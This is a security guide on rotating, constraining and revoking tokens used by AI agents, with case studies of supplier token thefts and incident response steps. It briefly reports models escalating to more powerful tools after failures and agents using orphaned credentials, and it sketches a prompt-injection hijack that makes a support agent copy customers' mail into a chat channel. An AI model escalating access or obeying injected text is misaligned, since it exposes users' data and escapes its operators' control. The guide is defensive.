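Some authorization servers accept the old refresh token for a few seconds after the client has used it. This prevents most false alarms, including those from lost replies, but a thief who uses the old token within those seconds also gets a new one without triggering an alarm. A team that controls this setting should start with a lock and add a short grace period only if false alarms continue.

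### What MCP requires

In May 2026, the NSA wrote that the core MCP specification doesn't mandate any token lifecycle management. It said that some drafts list expiry and rotation as best practices, but that the protocol doesn't specify how to refresh or revoke tokens or control their reuse.

This was too strong. The NSA cited the protocol's November 2025 revision, which already required authorization servers to rotate refresh tokens for public clients and MCP servers to reject expired tokens. The current rules, in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), repeat the rotation requirement in the same words.

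The NSA's broader complaint still has merit. The specification only recommends short-lived access tokens and sets no maximum lifetime, so an authorization server can issue tokens valid for a year without violating it. The rotation requirement covers only public clients, and the rules apply only to connections that use MCP authorization, which excludes local servers and any remote server whose operator didn't implement it.

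The requirement also applies to the authorization server. Its administrator can check compliance in a few minutes by refreshing once in a test account, then sending the first refresh token again. The second attempt should fail, and if the server detects reuse, the newer refresh token should stop working too.

None of this covers the credential that the MCP server uses to access the service. The support desk's ticket server might issue hourly tokens to its callers and rotate every refresh token, but still access the ticket system with a key from 2023.

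### Why static keys cause so much trouble

In its post on agent identity, NIST objects to static keys because they don't prove who is calling. Agents make this worse by carrying keys across many networks and tools. NIST adds that many teams run agents for only a few minutes but give them credentials that last far longer.

NIST also describes API keys as broad and without scopes, which is true of many. But a fine-grained GitHub token is also a static key, and its owner can restrict it to one repository. The objection that nobody can tell a thief from the owner applies to both kinds of key.

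Leaked keys can keep working for years. NHIMG's *just in time workload access exposes the limits of standing privilege* cites a 2026 GitGuardian report in which 64% of the secrets that worked in 2022 still worked four years later. If secrets stopped working at a steady rate, about 11% would stop each year, and half would last more than six years. The figure covers secrets that GitGuardian had found and tested, so it doesn't describe company keys in general. All of those secrets had already leaked, yet in most cases nobody had revoked them or set them to expire.

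### Replacing a static key

The way to replace a key without an interruption is to have two working keys for a short time. For the support agent's ticket key, the procedure looks like this:

1. **Find every use of the key.** Record its owner, its purpose, its permissions, where copies exist and which programs depend on it. Identify the key by its name or last four characters, so that the inventory doesn't become another place to steal it from.
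2. **Create a second key.** Give it only the permissions that the agent needs now, which may be fewer than the first key has.
3. **Switch the programs over.** Put the new key in the secret store, reload or restart each program, and test one read and one harmless change.
4. **Check the service's logs.** Look for requests that still use the first key, and trace each one to a program. Wait long enough to include jobs that run only weekly or monthly.
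5. **Revoke the first key.** If the service can disable a key without deleting it, do that first, since it is easier to reverse.
6. **Test that the first key fails.** Then delete the remaining copies.

NHIMG also recommends using the inventory to find programs that could move from static keys to short-lived credentials. If the team can eliminate a key in step 1, it can skip the other five steps for that key, both now and in three months.

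Step 4 is easy to skip because the agent already works with the new key. But a forgotten script may still use the old one, and without this step the team would learn about it only when the script fails. If the service doesn't record which key each request used, the team can disable the old key for an hour during the working day and see what breaks.

Step 6 catches a different mistake. Somebody may have revoked the wrong key, or deleted a key from the secret store without revoking it at the service. On Linux or macOS, the test might look like this:

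```
printf 'Authorization: Bearer %s\n' "$OLD_KEY" |
  curl -s -w '\n%{http_code}\n' -H @- \
  https://tickets.example.com/api/me
```

The command should return a 401. The same command with the new key should return a 200, which confirms that the address is right and that the old key didn't fail for some other reason. Some services report errors in the body of a response with status 200, so the command prints the body too. Passing the header through `printf` keeps the key out of the list of running commands.

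The overlap lengthens the life of the old key. If a team creates a new key every 90 days and leaves the old one working for another 14, each key lasts 104 days. The extra 14 days are a reasonable tradeoff for avoiding an outage when there is no sign of theft. If a key has leaked, the team has to revoke it first and repair the agent afterwards, as the section on responding to a leak explains.

#### Services that allow only one key

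Some services allow only one key per account, and creating a new key immediately invalidates the old one. The team can get around this with a second account that has the same permissions. It creates a key for the second account, switches the agent to it, and then revokes the key on the first. At the next rotation, it switches back. The second account may need its own licence, and the agent's changes will appear under two names, so both names should show that they belong to the same agent.

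If a second account isn't possible, the team has to plan a short interruption. The team stops the agent from taking new tasks, lets the current ones finish, creates the new key, puts it in the secret store, restarts the MCP server and tests a call. This can take less than a minute if the only copy of the key is in a broker, but it could take a day if there are copies on 20 laptops. That is a good reason to move the key into a broker before its next replacement.

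#### Servers that read the key only at startup

If somebody changes the file that supplies a server's environment variables, the running server keeps using the old key. The agent keeps working until the team revokes that key, possibly a week later, and then fails. By then, the team may not connect the failure with the earlier change.

For a remote MCP server, the team can start a second copy with the new key, send new requests to it, and stop the first copy once it finishes its work. The July revision of MCP makes this easier because requests no longer depend on a protocol-level session. A server that keeps half-finished exports in memory still has to complete them or save them where the second copy can read them.

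With a local server, each employee usually has to restart the AI application that launched it. Some laptops will be asleep and some employees will be on holiday, so the log check in step 4 matters more here than an email asking everyone to restart.

A developer can avoid the restart by having the server fetch the key from the secret store and cache it for only a few minutes. If the service returns a 401, the server fetches the key again and retries once. It shouldn't retry indefinitely, because a revoked key would then produce a stream of failed requests that could look like an attack.

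### Tasks that outlast their token

Suppose an employee asks the support agent to classify all 18,000 tickets in the project, which takes three hours. The client's access token lasts one hour, so it will expire at least twice during the task. The Agentic AI Foundation cites long tasks like this as a reason the July revision includes text on refresh tokens, since traditional OAuth setups often assumed shorter interactions.

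The client should refresh the token shortly before it expires, for example after 50 minutes. If several agents start together, each should add a random delay of a minute or two so that they don't all contact the authorization server at the same time. If a call still returns a 401, the client can refresh the token and repeat the call. This is normally safe even for calls that change data, because an MCP server has to check the token before it processes the request.

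The server's own credential can cause a worse problem. Suppose a single tool marks a ticket urgent and then posts a note in the billing channel. The ticket system accepts the change, but the chat token has expired, so the tool returns an error. Repeating the whole call is harmless here because the ticket is already marked urgent. But if the tool had posted the note first and then failed to update the ticket, a retry would post the note twice. The NSA points out that MCP doesn't enforce idempotency, which means that repeating an operation has no further effect. The tool therefore needs an identifier for each task so that it can recognize a repeated request and complete only the missing part.

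The client should handle token expiry before an error reaches the model, so that the model doesn't look for other ways to get access. ToolPrivBench showed that models sometimes respond to a temporary failure by choosing a more powerful tool. NIST warns that an agent may also find orphaned credentials, which no longer have an owner, and use them to gain more access.

An agent that works overnight needs a plan for when a credential refresh fails. It should record which tickets it has finished, stop, and ask an employee to sign in again. If it starts from the beginning the next morning, it wastes the night's work and may repeat changes.

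Temporary access shouldn't be refreshed automatically. If an employee's request led to a ten-minute grant to change ticket 4812, the client shouldn't be able to extend it. The trusted component that issued the grant has to decide whether the task is still running and still needs the access.

### Tokens that need a private key

A stolen bearer token works because the server doesn't check who sends it. A sender-constrained token works only with a private key that the real client holds. NIST recommends one such method, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), to counter many kinds of token theft.

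With DPoP, the client first generates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and sends the public one to the authorization server, along with a signature that proves it has the private key. The authorization server puts a hash of the public key into the token. For each later request, the client signs a new proof:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: tickets-mcp.example.com
Authorization: DPoP ACCESS_TOKEN
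DPoP: SIGNED_PROOF

Contents of the proof:
{"htm": "POST",
 "htu": "https://tickets-mcp.example.com/mcp",
 "iat": 1796400000,
 "jti": "RANDOM_ID",
 "ath": "HASH_OF_ACCESS_TOKEN"}
```

The proof contains the request method, the address, the time, a random identifier and a hash of the token. Its header contains the public key. The server checks the signature and compares the public key's hash with the one in the token. Someone who finds only the token in a log file can't produce a valid proof. If the authorization server also ties refresh tokens to the key, a copied refresh token won't work on its own either.

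The proof doesn't cover the request body, and in MCP a harmless search and a ticket deletion can both be POST requests to the same address. An attacker who copies a fresh proof and the token could therefore attach both to a different tool call. The server should reject proofs older than about a minute and remember the identifiers of recent ones, so that each proof works only once.

DPoP also fails if the thief copies the private key. An agent that stores the key and the token in the same folder gains little from DPoP. Keeping the key in hardware that never releases it is better, although malware on the machine could still use the hardware to sign requests. DPoP doesn't stop a hijacked agent, because the agent is the real client and its proofs are valid.

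Both the authorization server and the server that receives the token have to support DPoP. Identity products such as Okta and Keycloak can issue DPoP tokens, which helps a company that also controls its MCP servers. But the core MCP specification requires clients to send tokens with the word "Bearer" and doesn't include DPoP among its standards, so a company can't expect other people's clients and servers to use it. For Gmail, Outlook, Slack, GitHub and Jira, a team should assume that a copied token works without proof of a key unless the service's documentation says otherwise.

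An authorization server that supports DPoP normally lists `dpop_signing_alg_values_supported` in its metadata and returns the token type `DPoP` instead of `Bearer`. The team should also send the MCP server a DPoP token without a proof. If the server accepts it, the token is being treated as an ordinary bearer token, and the extra key adds no protection.

### NIST's guidance on token lifetimes

NIST (2026) finalized NISTIR 8587, its guidance on protecting tokens, on 15 September, though NIST's post on agent identity still describes it as a draft. The guidance is for US federal agencies and their cloud providers, and it is voluntary unless a policy or contract requires it. In Biometric Update's *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, a co-author says that anyone who uses tokens to manage access can learn from it.

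The December 2025 draft of *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) recommended that access tokens last no more than an hour. The final version adds high-level considerations for AI agents' access, according to Biometric Update.

The draft allowed organizations to adjust the one-hour lifetime according to their other protections. A service that can revoke tokens at once, notice unusual use or restrict tokens to registered devices can more safely allow a longer lifetime. For refresh tokens that programs use without a person present, Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommended compromise detection and device registration, with revocation and proof of possession where possible. An overnight support agent uses tokens in much this way, but few small teams could provide all four protections. A shorter refresh token lifetime is an easier substitute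 for them.

An access token's lifetime matters because revoking the token may not stop its use immediately. Many servers check a signed token without contacting the authorization server, so they accept a revoked token until it expires. Biometric Update reports that the final guidance describes ways to share revocation status but says that revocation across a whole system isn't always possible. The authorization server can still refuse the next refresh, which ends a thief's access within an hour if access tokens last an hour.

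A company that runs its own authorization server also has to rotate the key that signs its tokens. Anyone who steals that key can forge tokens for any user, and the servers will accept them. The draft guidance set maximum periods of 30 days for a signing key shared by several cloud customers, three months for one that serves a single customer, and one year for one used on the organization's own premises. The final guidance bases the periods on risk instead, and recommends no more than 90 days for high-impact systems and less than a year for the rest.

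Replacing a signing key requires the same kind of overlap as replacing a ticket key. The authorization server publishes the new public key before it starts signing with the new private one, and keeps the old public key available until the last token signed with the old private key expires. The overlap can be short if tokens last an hour, but if some last 30 days, the old key has to remain trusted for another 30 days or those tokens will fail early.

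### Whether fixed schedules are worth the trouble

The exposure formula supports critics of fixed schedules. If a theft is discovered after ten days, a 90-day schedule shortens the thief's access by only 13 hours on average, while a thief who reads ten messages a second can copy all 30,000 in the support mailbox in 50 minutes. Each manual replacement can also break the agent or leave another copy of the key on somebody's laptop. A company with 40 static keys would make about 160 replacements a year, and if one in 50 went wrong, it would have about three interruptions a year.

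But the ten days are an assumption. GitGuardian's figure suggests that many leaked secrets go unnoticed or unaddressed for years. In those cases, a 90-day schedule limits exposure that would otherwise be open-ended. It also forces someone to identify the key's owner and users at least four times a year, and lets the team practice replacing keys before an emergency. The usual objection to forced password changes, that people choose weaker passwords, doesn't apply to randomly generated keys.

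Both sides have more reason to object to static keys than to argue about how often to rotate them. Help Net Security's *A new way to think about zero trust for workloads* (2025) reports that researchers at the security company SentinelOne propose replacing static keys with verifiable tokens that expire within minutes. They argue that static keys are incompatible with zero trust, in which a system verifies each request instead of trusting a program because of where it runs. Their proposal works only if the service accepts such tokens, and the ticket system an agent uses may not accept them.

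For keys that have to remain, scheduled rotation makes most sense when it is automated. Each replacement then takes so little work that the team can rotate keys every month or week, often enough to get a real benefit according to the formula. If the team discovers thefts after ten days on average, weekly rotation reduces the expected exposure from ten days to three and a half. But the software needs a credential with permission to create keys, and a thief who steals that credential can issue new keys after every rotation. The credential belongs in the broker or secret store, where the agent can't reach it, and it should be able to create keys only for the agent's own account.

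If people have to replace the support agent's ticket key by hand, doing so every 90 days is a defensible compromise. The team should also replace it immediately if its owner leaves, somebody pastes it into a chat, or a machine that held it turns out to have malware.

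## Responding when a token leaks

A team responding to a theft has to revoke the old credential before issuing a new one, unlike in a planned rotation, even if that stops the agent for a day. Four thefts from suppliers and a wave of stolen logins to Anthropic's Claude show how attackers get such credentials and what might have limited the damage.

### Five thefts compared

| Theft | What the attacker took | Scope and age | What the attacker reached | How it came to light | What ended the access |
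|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Access and refresh tokens | Salesforce and, for some customers, Gmail; ages not stated | Customer records, support cases, a few mailboxes | Not stated in Google's report | Revocation at Salesforce on 20 August, later at Google |
| Context.ai and Vercel, spring 2026 | An employee's Google OAuth token | "Allow All", less than a year old | The employee's accounts, then customers' stored keys | Context.ai found the break-in, and information from Vercel revealed the token theft | Not stated in either company's report |
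| Klue, June 2026 | Access and refresh tokens | Salesforce and other sales tools; the credential used to break in reportedly dated from 2022 | Contacts, sales and support data | Salesforce warned Klue | Klue replaced credentials on 12 June, and Salesforce disabled the connection on 17 June |
| Composio, May 2026 | Tokens for 5,042 connections, perhaps 5,241 API keys | Whatever each user had approved; ages not stated | Not fully known | Not stated in Composio's bulletin | Composio revoked the connections and deleted older API keys |
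| Claude logins, August 2026 | Browser sessions | The user's Claude account, for 28 days after the last use | Paid usage | Anthropic's systems detected the misuse | Anthropic signed users out |

#### Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. An attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, according to a company update quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* (2025). From there the attacker reached Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) account and took the tokens that connected Drift to customers' other systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that more than 700 organizations might be affected.

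Google and its security firm Mandiant found that from 8 to 18 August, the attacker used the tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce databases (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). The attacker first counted the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, then downloaded records, including up to 10,000 cases in one query, and later searched the text for AWS keys, passwords and other credentials. The theft exposed the 104 API tokens that Cloudflare found in its own support cases.

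A grant that excluded support cases would have prevented the attacker from reading those secrets, though this was an option only for customers who could use Drift without access to the cases. Shortening the lifetime of access tokens would have changed little, because the attacker also had refresh tokens. Any company that had stopped using Drift but left it connected could have avoided the theft by removing the grant.

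#### Context.ai and Vercel

In June 2025, Context.ai released an office product with AI agents that could act in a user's other applications. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) reports that an employee of Vercel, a cloud hosting company, signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Trend Micro (2026) traces the later breach to password-stealing malware at Context.ai around February 2026.

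In March, Context.ai stopped an intruder in its AWS environment, told one customer and shut down the product. It learned only in April that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens and had apparently used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace. Shutting down the product's servers doesn't revoke a token at Google, so a stolen copy can keep working.

According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and eventually decrypted some customers' environment variables. Customers had not marked these variables as "sensitive", but some contained working keys. Vercel doesn't explain how the attacker took over the Google account.

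Narrower scopes would probably have made the most difference here, because a token that could open only a few chosen documents would have been little help in taking over an account. Vercel's settings also allowed an employee to grant such broad access to a company account. Revoking the grant before the attacker used it would have worked, even after the theft. An expiry date on the access token alone would have done little if the attacker also had a refresh token.

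#### Klue

Klue makes market intelligence software that connects to customers' sales systems. Its *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) describes how an attacker used a stolen GitHub personal access token on 11 June to add code to Klue's integration service. The code collected customers' OAuth access and refresh tokens. Salesforce warned Klue the next day, and Klue disabled the affected programs and replaced the credentials that morning. CrowdStrike, the security company that investigated, couldn't determine how the attacker got the GitHub token.

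Other reports describe the credential differently. Huntress, one of the affected companies, described it as a long-dormant API credential made for an abandoned prototype, according to Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026). BetaKit's *Klue hack leads to customer data breach* dates it to a limited pilot in 2022. All these accounts may refer to the same token, but Klue's summary doesn't give its age or purpose.

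If the reports are right, deleting one unused credential would have blocked this route into Klue's systems, and a one-year expiry would have disabled it by 2023. Shorter-lived access tokens wouldn't have protected Klue's customers, because the attacker's code was inside the service that received the new ones. Narrower grants could have prevented the theft of support cases. FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026) reports that more than a dozen organizations confirmed they were affected, including several security companies. Klue has since blocked personal access tokens in its GitHub organization and moved to credentials that expire automatically.

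#### Composio

Composio connects agents to other companies' services, so it holds tokens for many customers. Its bulletin, Composio (2026), lists 5,001 leaked GitHub connections and 41 others, including 12 for Gmail. The company says these are about 0.3% of its active connections, which implies roughly 1.7 million in total. A cache that the attacker probably reached also held 5,241 of Composio's own API keys.

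The attacker got into an internal "agentic tool" that monitored Composio's systems and reported failed connections, then reached the systems that repair connections automatically. There, the attacker registered malicious tools and ran code where Composio carries out its customers' tool calls. Shorter token lifetimes would have made the copied tokens less useful later, but would not have helped while the attacker could still run code there.

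Narrower scopes would have helped in at least two places. One leaked GitHub token gave access to Composio's production code. The attacker also used employees' Gmail tokens to get into other internal systems through "magic links", which sign a person in from an email. A Gmail token that couldn't read message bodies would not have exposed those links. Removing unused grants would have helped a little too, since 19 of the 41 connections outside GitHub were Composio's own test accounts.

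### Which of these were failures of an agent

No report on the four supplier breaches describes a message tricking a customer's agent into giving away data. Drift and Context.ai sold AI products, but the attackers took the tokens from those companies' cloud accounts. They could have stolen tokens from any supplier that stores them the same way, and a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have prevented the thefts.

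Composio is a partial exception, because the attacker first got in through an agent. The bulletin doesn't say whether the attacker manipulated the agent's model or used an ordinary software flaw. Either way, a tool that only reports failures shouldn't have access to the systems that fix them.

The suppliers' first notices often understated the damage. Google's report on Drift initially repeated Salesloft's view that customers without a Salesforce connection were unaffected. Two days later, Google added that the attacker had read mail in a very small number of Google accounts, and told customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised. Hatz AI's *Composio Tool Deprecation* reports that Composio first indicated Hatz was unaffected, then late the same day recommended that all users replace their keys. A customer should therefore revoke every credential a breached supplier held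 without waiting to learn whether it was affected.

### The stolen Claude logins

In late August 2026, Anthropic emailed Claude users after malware on their computers had copied their login sessions. Notebookcheck's *Claude sessions stolen* found no public statement from the company by 31 August, but Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Warns Hackers Are Stealing Claude Sessions To Hijack Accounts* reproduces much of the email. When someone signs in, the site stores a session cookie in the browser so that they don't have to sign in again on every page. A thief who copies the cookie can use the account without the password or the second factor.

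Anthropic wrote in its email that the attackers used the sessions to consume paid usage, and didn't report that anyone reached Gmail, Drive or another connected service. But a thief with the session of a user who had connected those services could have tried. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude can search and read a connected user's mail and files. By default, it asks for approval before sending mail, but the thief could approve the request. The thief wouldn't need the user's Google password and would never see the Google token.

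Anthropic's *How do I log out of all active sessions?* gives the lifetime of a web session as 28 days from its last use. A shorter period wouldn't stop a thief who uses the session every day, but it would make old copies useless. Okta (2026) examined data that criminals released on 2 August from 5,871 infected computers. The data contained 561 Anthropic session tokens, 164 of them unexpired. Of 9,829 Google tokens, 9,213 were unexpired, and an unexpired one might let a thief open a mailbox without going through Claude.

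Removing an unused Gmail connection from Claude would have kept a thief with a stolen Claude session out of that mailbox. A read-only connection would have let the thief read mail through Claude but not send it. Neither measure would have stopped the thief from consuming the account's paid usage.

### What to do, in order

Suppose the support desk learns that somebody has copied the tokens for its mail connection. If that person got them from an infected laptop, the team should disconnect the laptop from the network and work from a clean one.

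1. Stop the agent. Pause its scheduled tasks and those that start when mail arrives, then stop its MCP servers. In ChatGPT, OpenAI explains, pausing a mail-triggered task stops it from processing new messages. Save the agent's logs and conversations, but don't let this delay the next step, because the thief doesn't need the agent.
2. Revoke the grant at the service. A Google user can do this on the account's connections page, and a Workspace administrator can manage apps under "API controls". Take a quick copy of the grant's details first. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) recommends saving Salesforce's list of apps, scopes and last activity before revoking anything.
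3. Revoke the refresh tokens and any static keys. Include the MCP server's upstream key, which the mail service's list of OAuth apps may not show.
4. End the sessions. Sign out everywhere from the mail account, the AI application and any administrator's account used on the same machine. In Claude, the "Log Out" button in the account settings ends sessions on all devices, while tokens for Claude Code have their own list.
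5. Read the service's logs to find out what the thief did.
6. Replace every secret the token could read, starting with those that give the most access.
7. Warn the people and companies affected.
8. Reconnect the agent with less access, once the original leak is closed.

For step 3, many authorization servers accept a request like this one:

```
POST /revoke HTTP/1.1
Host: auth.example.com

token=REFRESH_TOKEN
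&token_type_hint=refresh_token
&client_id=CLIENT_ID
```

Under the OAuth revocation standard, the server returns HTTP 200 even if it doesn't recognize the token. So after revoking a token, the team should try to refresh with it and check that the attempt fails.

#### Reading the logs

The agent's log shows only what the agent did, so the team has to compare it with the service's log. Suppose the mail service recorded 2,300 reads with the leaked token in one morning, and the agent's log accounts for 300. The other 2,000 came from someone else, or from a program that nobody knew was using the token. The team may be able to tell which from the network addresses and program names recorded with those reads.

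Larsen and colleagues published the program names and IP addresses used in the Drift attack. One name, "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0", is easy to search for, but other programs used the default name of a common Python library. Many of the addresses belonged to Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, so Mandiant recommended looking for any activity from Tor, not just from the listed addresses. The attacker had deleted the query jobs, but the logs survived.

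The search should start from the earliest date the theft could have happened, which may be long before the supplier announced it. Some services show customers only part of their logs. RH-ISAC's *Icarus Threat Group Claims Salesforce Data Theft in Klue Supply Chain Breach* (2026) recommends asking vendors for missing logs, and Google suggested that Drift's customers ask Salesforce for the exact queries the attackers ran.

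#### Replacing the secrets

If the log names each message the thief opened, the team can start with those. If it shows only a bulk export, or nothing useful, every secret within the token's reach needs replacing. On Linux or macOS, this command searches a folder of exported tickets for some of the terms that Google recommended:

```
grep -rlEi 'AKIA|snowflakecomputing\.com|password|secret' exported-tickets/
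```

Many AWS keys begin with AKIA. The command lists the matching files without printing the secrets. It will miss keys with no recognizable format, so a scanner such as TruffleHog should follow.

The team should also investigate sign-in links. In the earlier example, the passwords for six company accounts could be reset through the support mailbox. The team should check each account for logins and password changes since the theft, and check the mailbox for new forwarding rules.

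#### Warning others and reconnecting

The support desk should tell the customers whose messages the thief could read, and any company whose keys were in those messages. Laws and contracts may set deadlines for these notices, so whoever handles legal and contractual duties needs to hear about the leak on the first day. Thieves may also write to the victims. FINRA warned that Klue's attackers were sending extortion emails, and advised firms to remind employees to trust only official support channels.

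New credentials don't help if the leak is still open. Anthropic told its users to remove the malware first, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (2026) lists the remaining steps, such as changing the password for the email account linked to Claude. A security professional quoted by Notebookcheck went further and recommended wiping the computer, because such malware often leaves copies that reinstall it. If a supplier was breached, the customer should wait for evidence that the attacker is out before issuing new credentials.

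The new grant should include only the permissions the task needs, rather than copy those on the old consent page. For a shared connection to Google, Anthropic's documentation recommends a dedicated account that has no access until somebody shares a folder or calendar with it. Restricting which network addresses can use a credential also helps, but the restrictions need testing. After its breach, Composio limited existing keys to addresses that each customer had recently used, and valid requests from VPNs then failed with a 403.

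### Why a revoked token can keep working

Some services look up the access token in a central record on each request, so a leaked token stops working once an administrator deletes its entry. Servers that check signed tokens without this lookup accept a revoked token until it expires.

If the support desk revokes the mail grant at 11:05 and the thief's signed access token expires at 11:50, the thief may still have access for another 45 minutes. That is long enough to copy most of the support mailbox at ten messages a second.

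A team can shorten this period by changing something that the service checks on every request. In Jira, an administrator can remove the agent's account from the support project. On its own MCP server, the company can reject the stolen token by its identifier or turn the server off. It could also have the server check every token with the authorization server, which adds a request each time.

Microsoft has a system called continuous access evaluation, in which services receive news of certain events and cut access before the token expires. Everywan lists the five events:

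- An administrator disables or deletes the account.
- Someone changes or resets the password.
- Someone turns on multi-factor authentication for the account.
- An administrator revokes all of the user's refresh tokens.
- Microsoft's risk detection rates the user as high risk.

Malware on the user's computer doesn't by itself trigger revocation, so an administrator who hears about an infection should revoke the user's tokens at once rather than rely on risk detection.

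A few tokens can't be revoked in the usual way. Composio reports that this affected under 5% of its connections. For some apps that a Workspace administrator had approved, Google returned "not revocable" even though the token still worked, so the customer's administrator had to remove the app in the Workspace console.

### Steps that don't end access

| Step | What may still work |
|---|---|
| Deleting a key from the latest version of a file | The key, which anyone can also find in the file's history |
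| Deleting the connection in the agent's settings | The token at the service |
| Closing an account with a breached supplier | Every key the supplier had stored |
| Removing malware | The tokens and cookies it had already sent |
| Signing out of the AI application | Static keys and other services' tokens copied from the same machine |
| Changing a password | Existing sessions, OAuth tokens and static keys |

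Vercel tells customers to replace exposed keys before deleting a project, because deletion removes the list of keys to replace while the keys still work on other systems. Composio similarly warns that deleting a connection in its product doesn't guarantee that the token stops working at the connected service.

The effect of a password change on a leaked token depends on the service and the kind of token. GiveMe5, whose app connects to Google accounts, says Google can revoke some apps' tokens after a password change, but warns that users may still have to remove the app themselves. At Microsoft, a password change can cut off a user's sessions through continuous access evaluation, but it doesn't affect an agent with application permissions, which signs in with its own credentials. A Slack bot token belongs to the app, so changing the password of the employee who installed the app doesn't replace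 the token. The security company Gridinsoft advises against assuming that a password change ends existing sessions unless the service confirms it.

### When the agent was hijacked and no token left

If text in a customer's message makes the support agent copy other customers' mail into the billing channel, but the tokens stay in the credential broker, stopping the agent ends the attack because the attacker has no other way to use the agent's access. The team can then take its time examining the evidence, but it should save the full conversation before anyone restarts the host.

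Replacing the tokens wouldn't help, because the restarted agent would read the same message again. The team first has to find the text by working back from the first unwanted tool call through everything the model had read before it. The team should then remove the text from the mailbox and from anything the agent carries over between tasks. It should also check the tickets and channels where the agent may have copied the text, since another agent might read it there.

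The service's log is less helpful in this case, because checking it against lists of suspicious addresses turns up nothing. The team has to compare the tool calls with what employees asked for. If an employee asked the agent to mark one ticket urgent and it then read 400 messages, those reads are part of the attack.

Next, the team should work out what the agent changed and what data left the company. It can use ticket histories to reverse most edits. Data may have left in replies, chat posts or the URLs the agent opened, so the team should check the arguments of those tool calls as well as the tools' names. It should replace any secret the agent sent out and warn the affected customers, as it would after a token theft.

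The team should follow the full procedure for stolen tokens if the agent could have read its own credentials, for example from a configuration file or an environment variable, or if a token appears anywhere in the conversation or in tool output. If the logs don't show whether a token was exposed, the team should replace the tokens anyway, because an unnecessary replacement does less harm than leaving a leaked token active.

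Operators should remove one of the abilities that made the attack possible before they return the agent to service. In this example, they could restrict the chat tool to a ticket number and a fixed sentence, so that the agent cannot paste a customer's mail into the channel.

### Finding grants that nobody uses

Teams can remove many unused grants before a supplier loses them. The review should start from each service's own list, because a company's inventory of approved tools won't include the one that an employee tried for an afternoon. Salesforce's "OAuth Usage by User" report includes scopes and last activity, and Google offers lists for both users and administrators. An invented extract might look like this:

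| Grant | Last used | Owner | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent, mail | Today | Support manager | Keep, and compare the scopes with the current tasks |
| Meeting summarizer, mail and files | Seven months ago | An employee who tried it once | Revoke |
| Ticket export from a pilot | Two years ago | Nobody | Disable for a week, then revoke |
| Sales chat tool, all customer records | Today | Nobody | Find out who is using it, today |

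The last row is the most urgent. Recent use of a grant doesn't prove that anyone in the company needs it. A supplier's software may keep syncing data long after the company has stopped using the product, and a thief's requests also count as activity.

Static keys need a separate search, since they usually don't appear among OAuth grants. Klue's abandoned prototype suggests that whoever ends a pilot should revoke its credentials the same day, while somebody still remembers what they were for. Credentials given an expiry date at the start will lapse even if people forget to end the pilot.

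Administrators can also catch new grants by setting Google Workspace to block an app until they have reviewed it. Employees who try to connect Claude before then see a message that it needs review. The review takes time, but it would have given Vercel a chance to question "Allow All" before anyone could steal the token.
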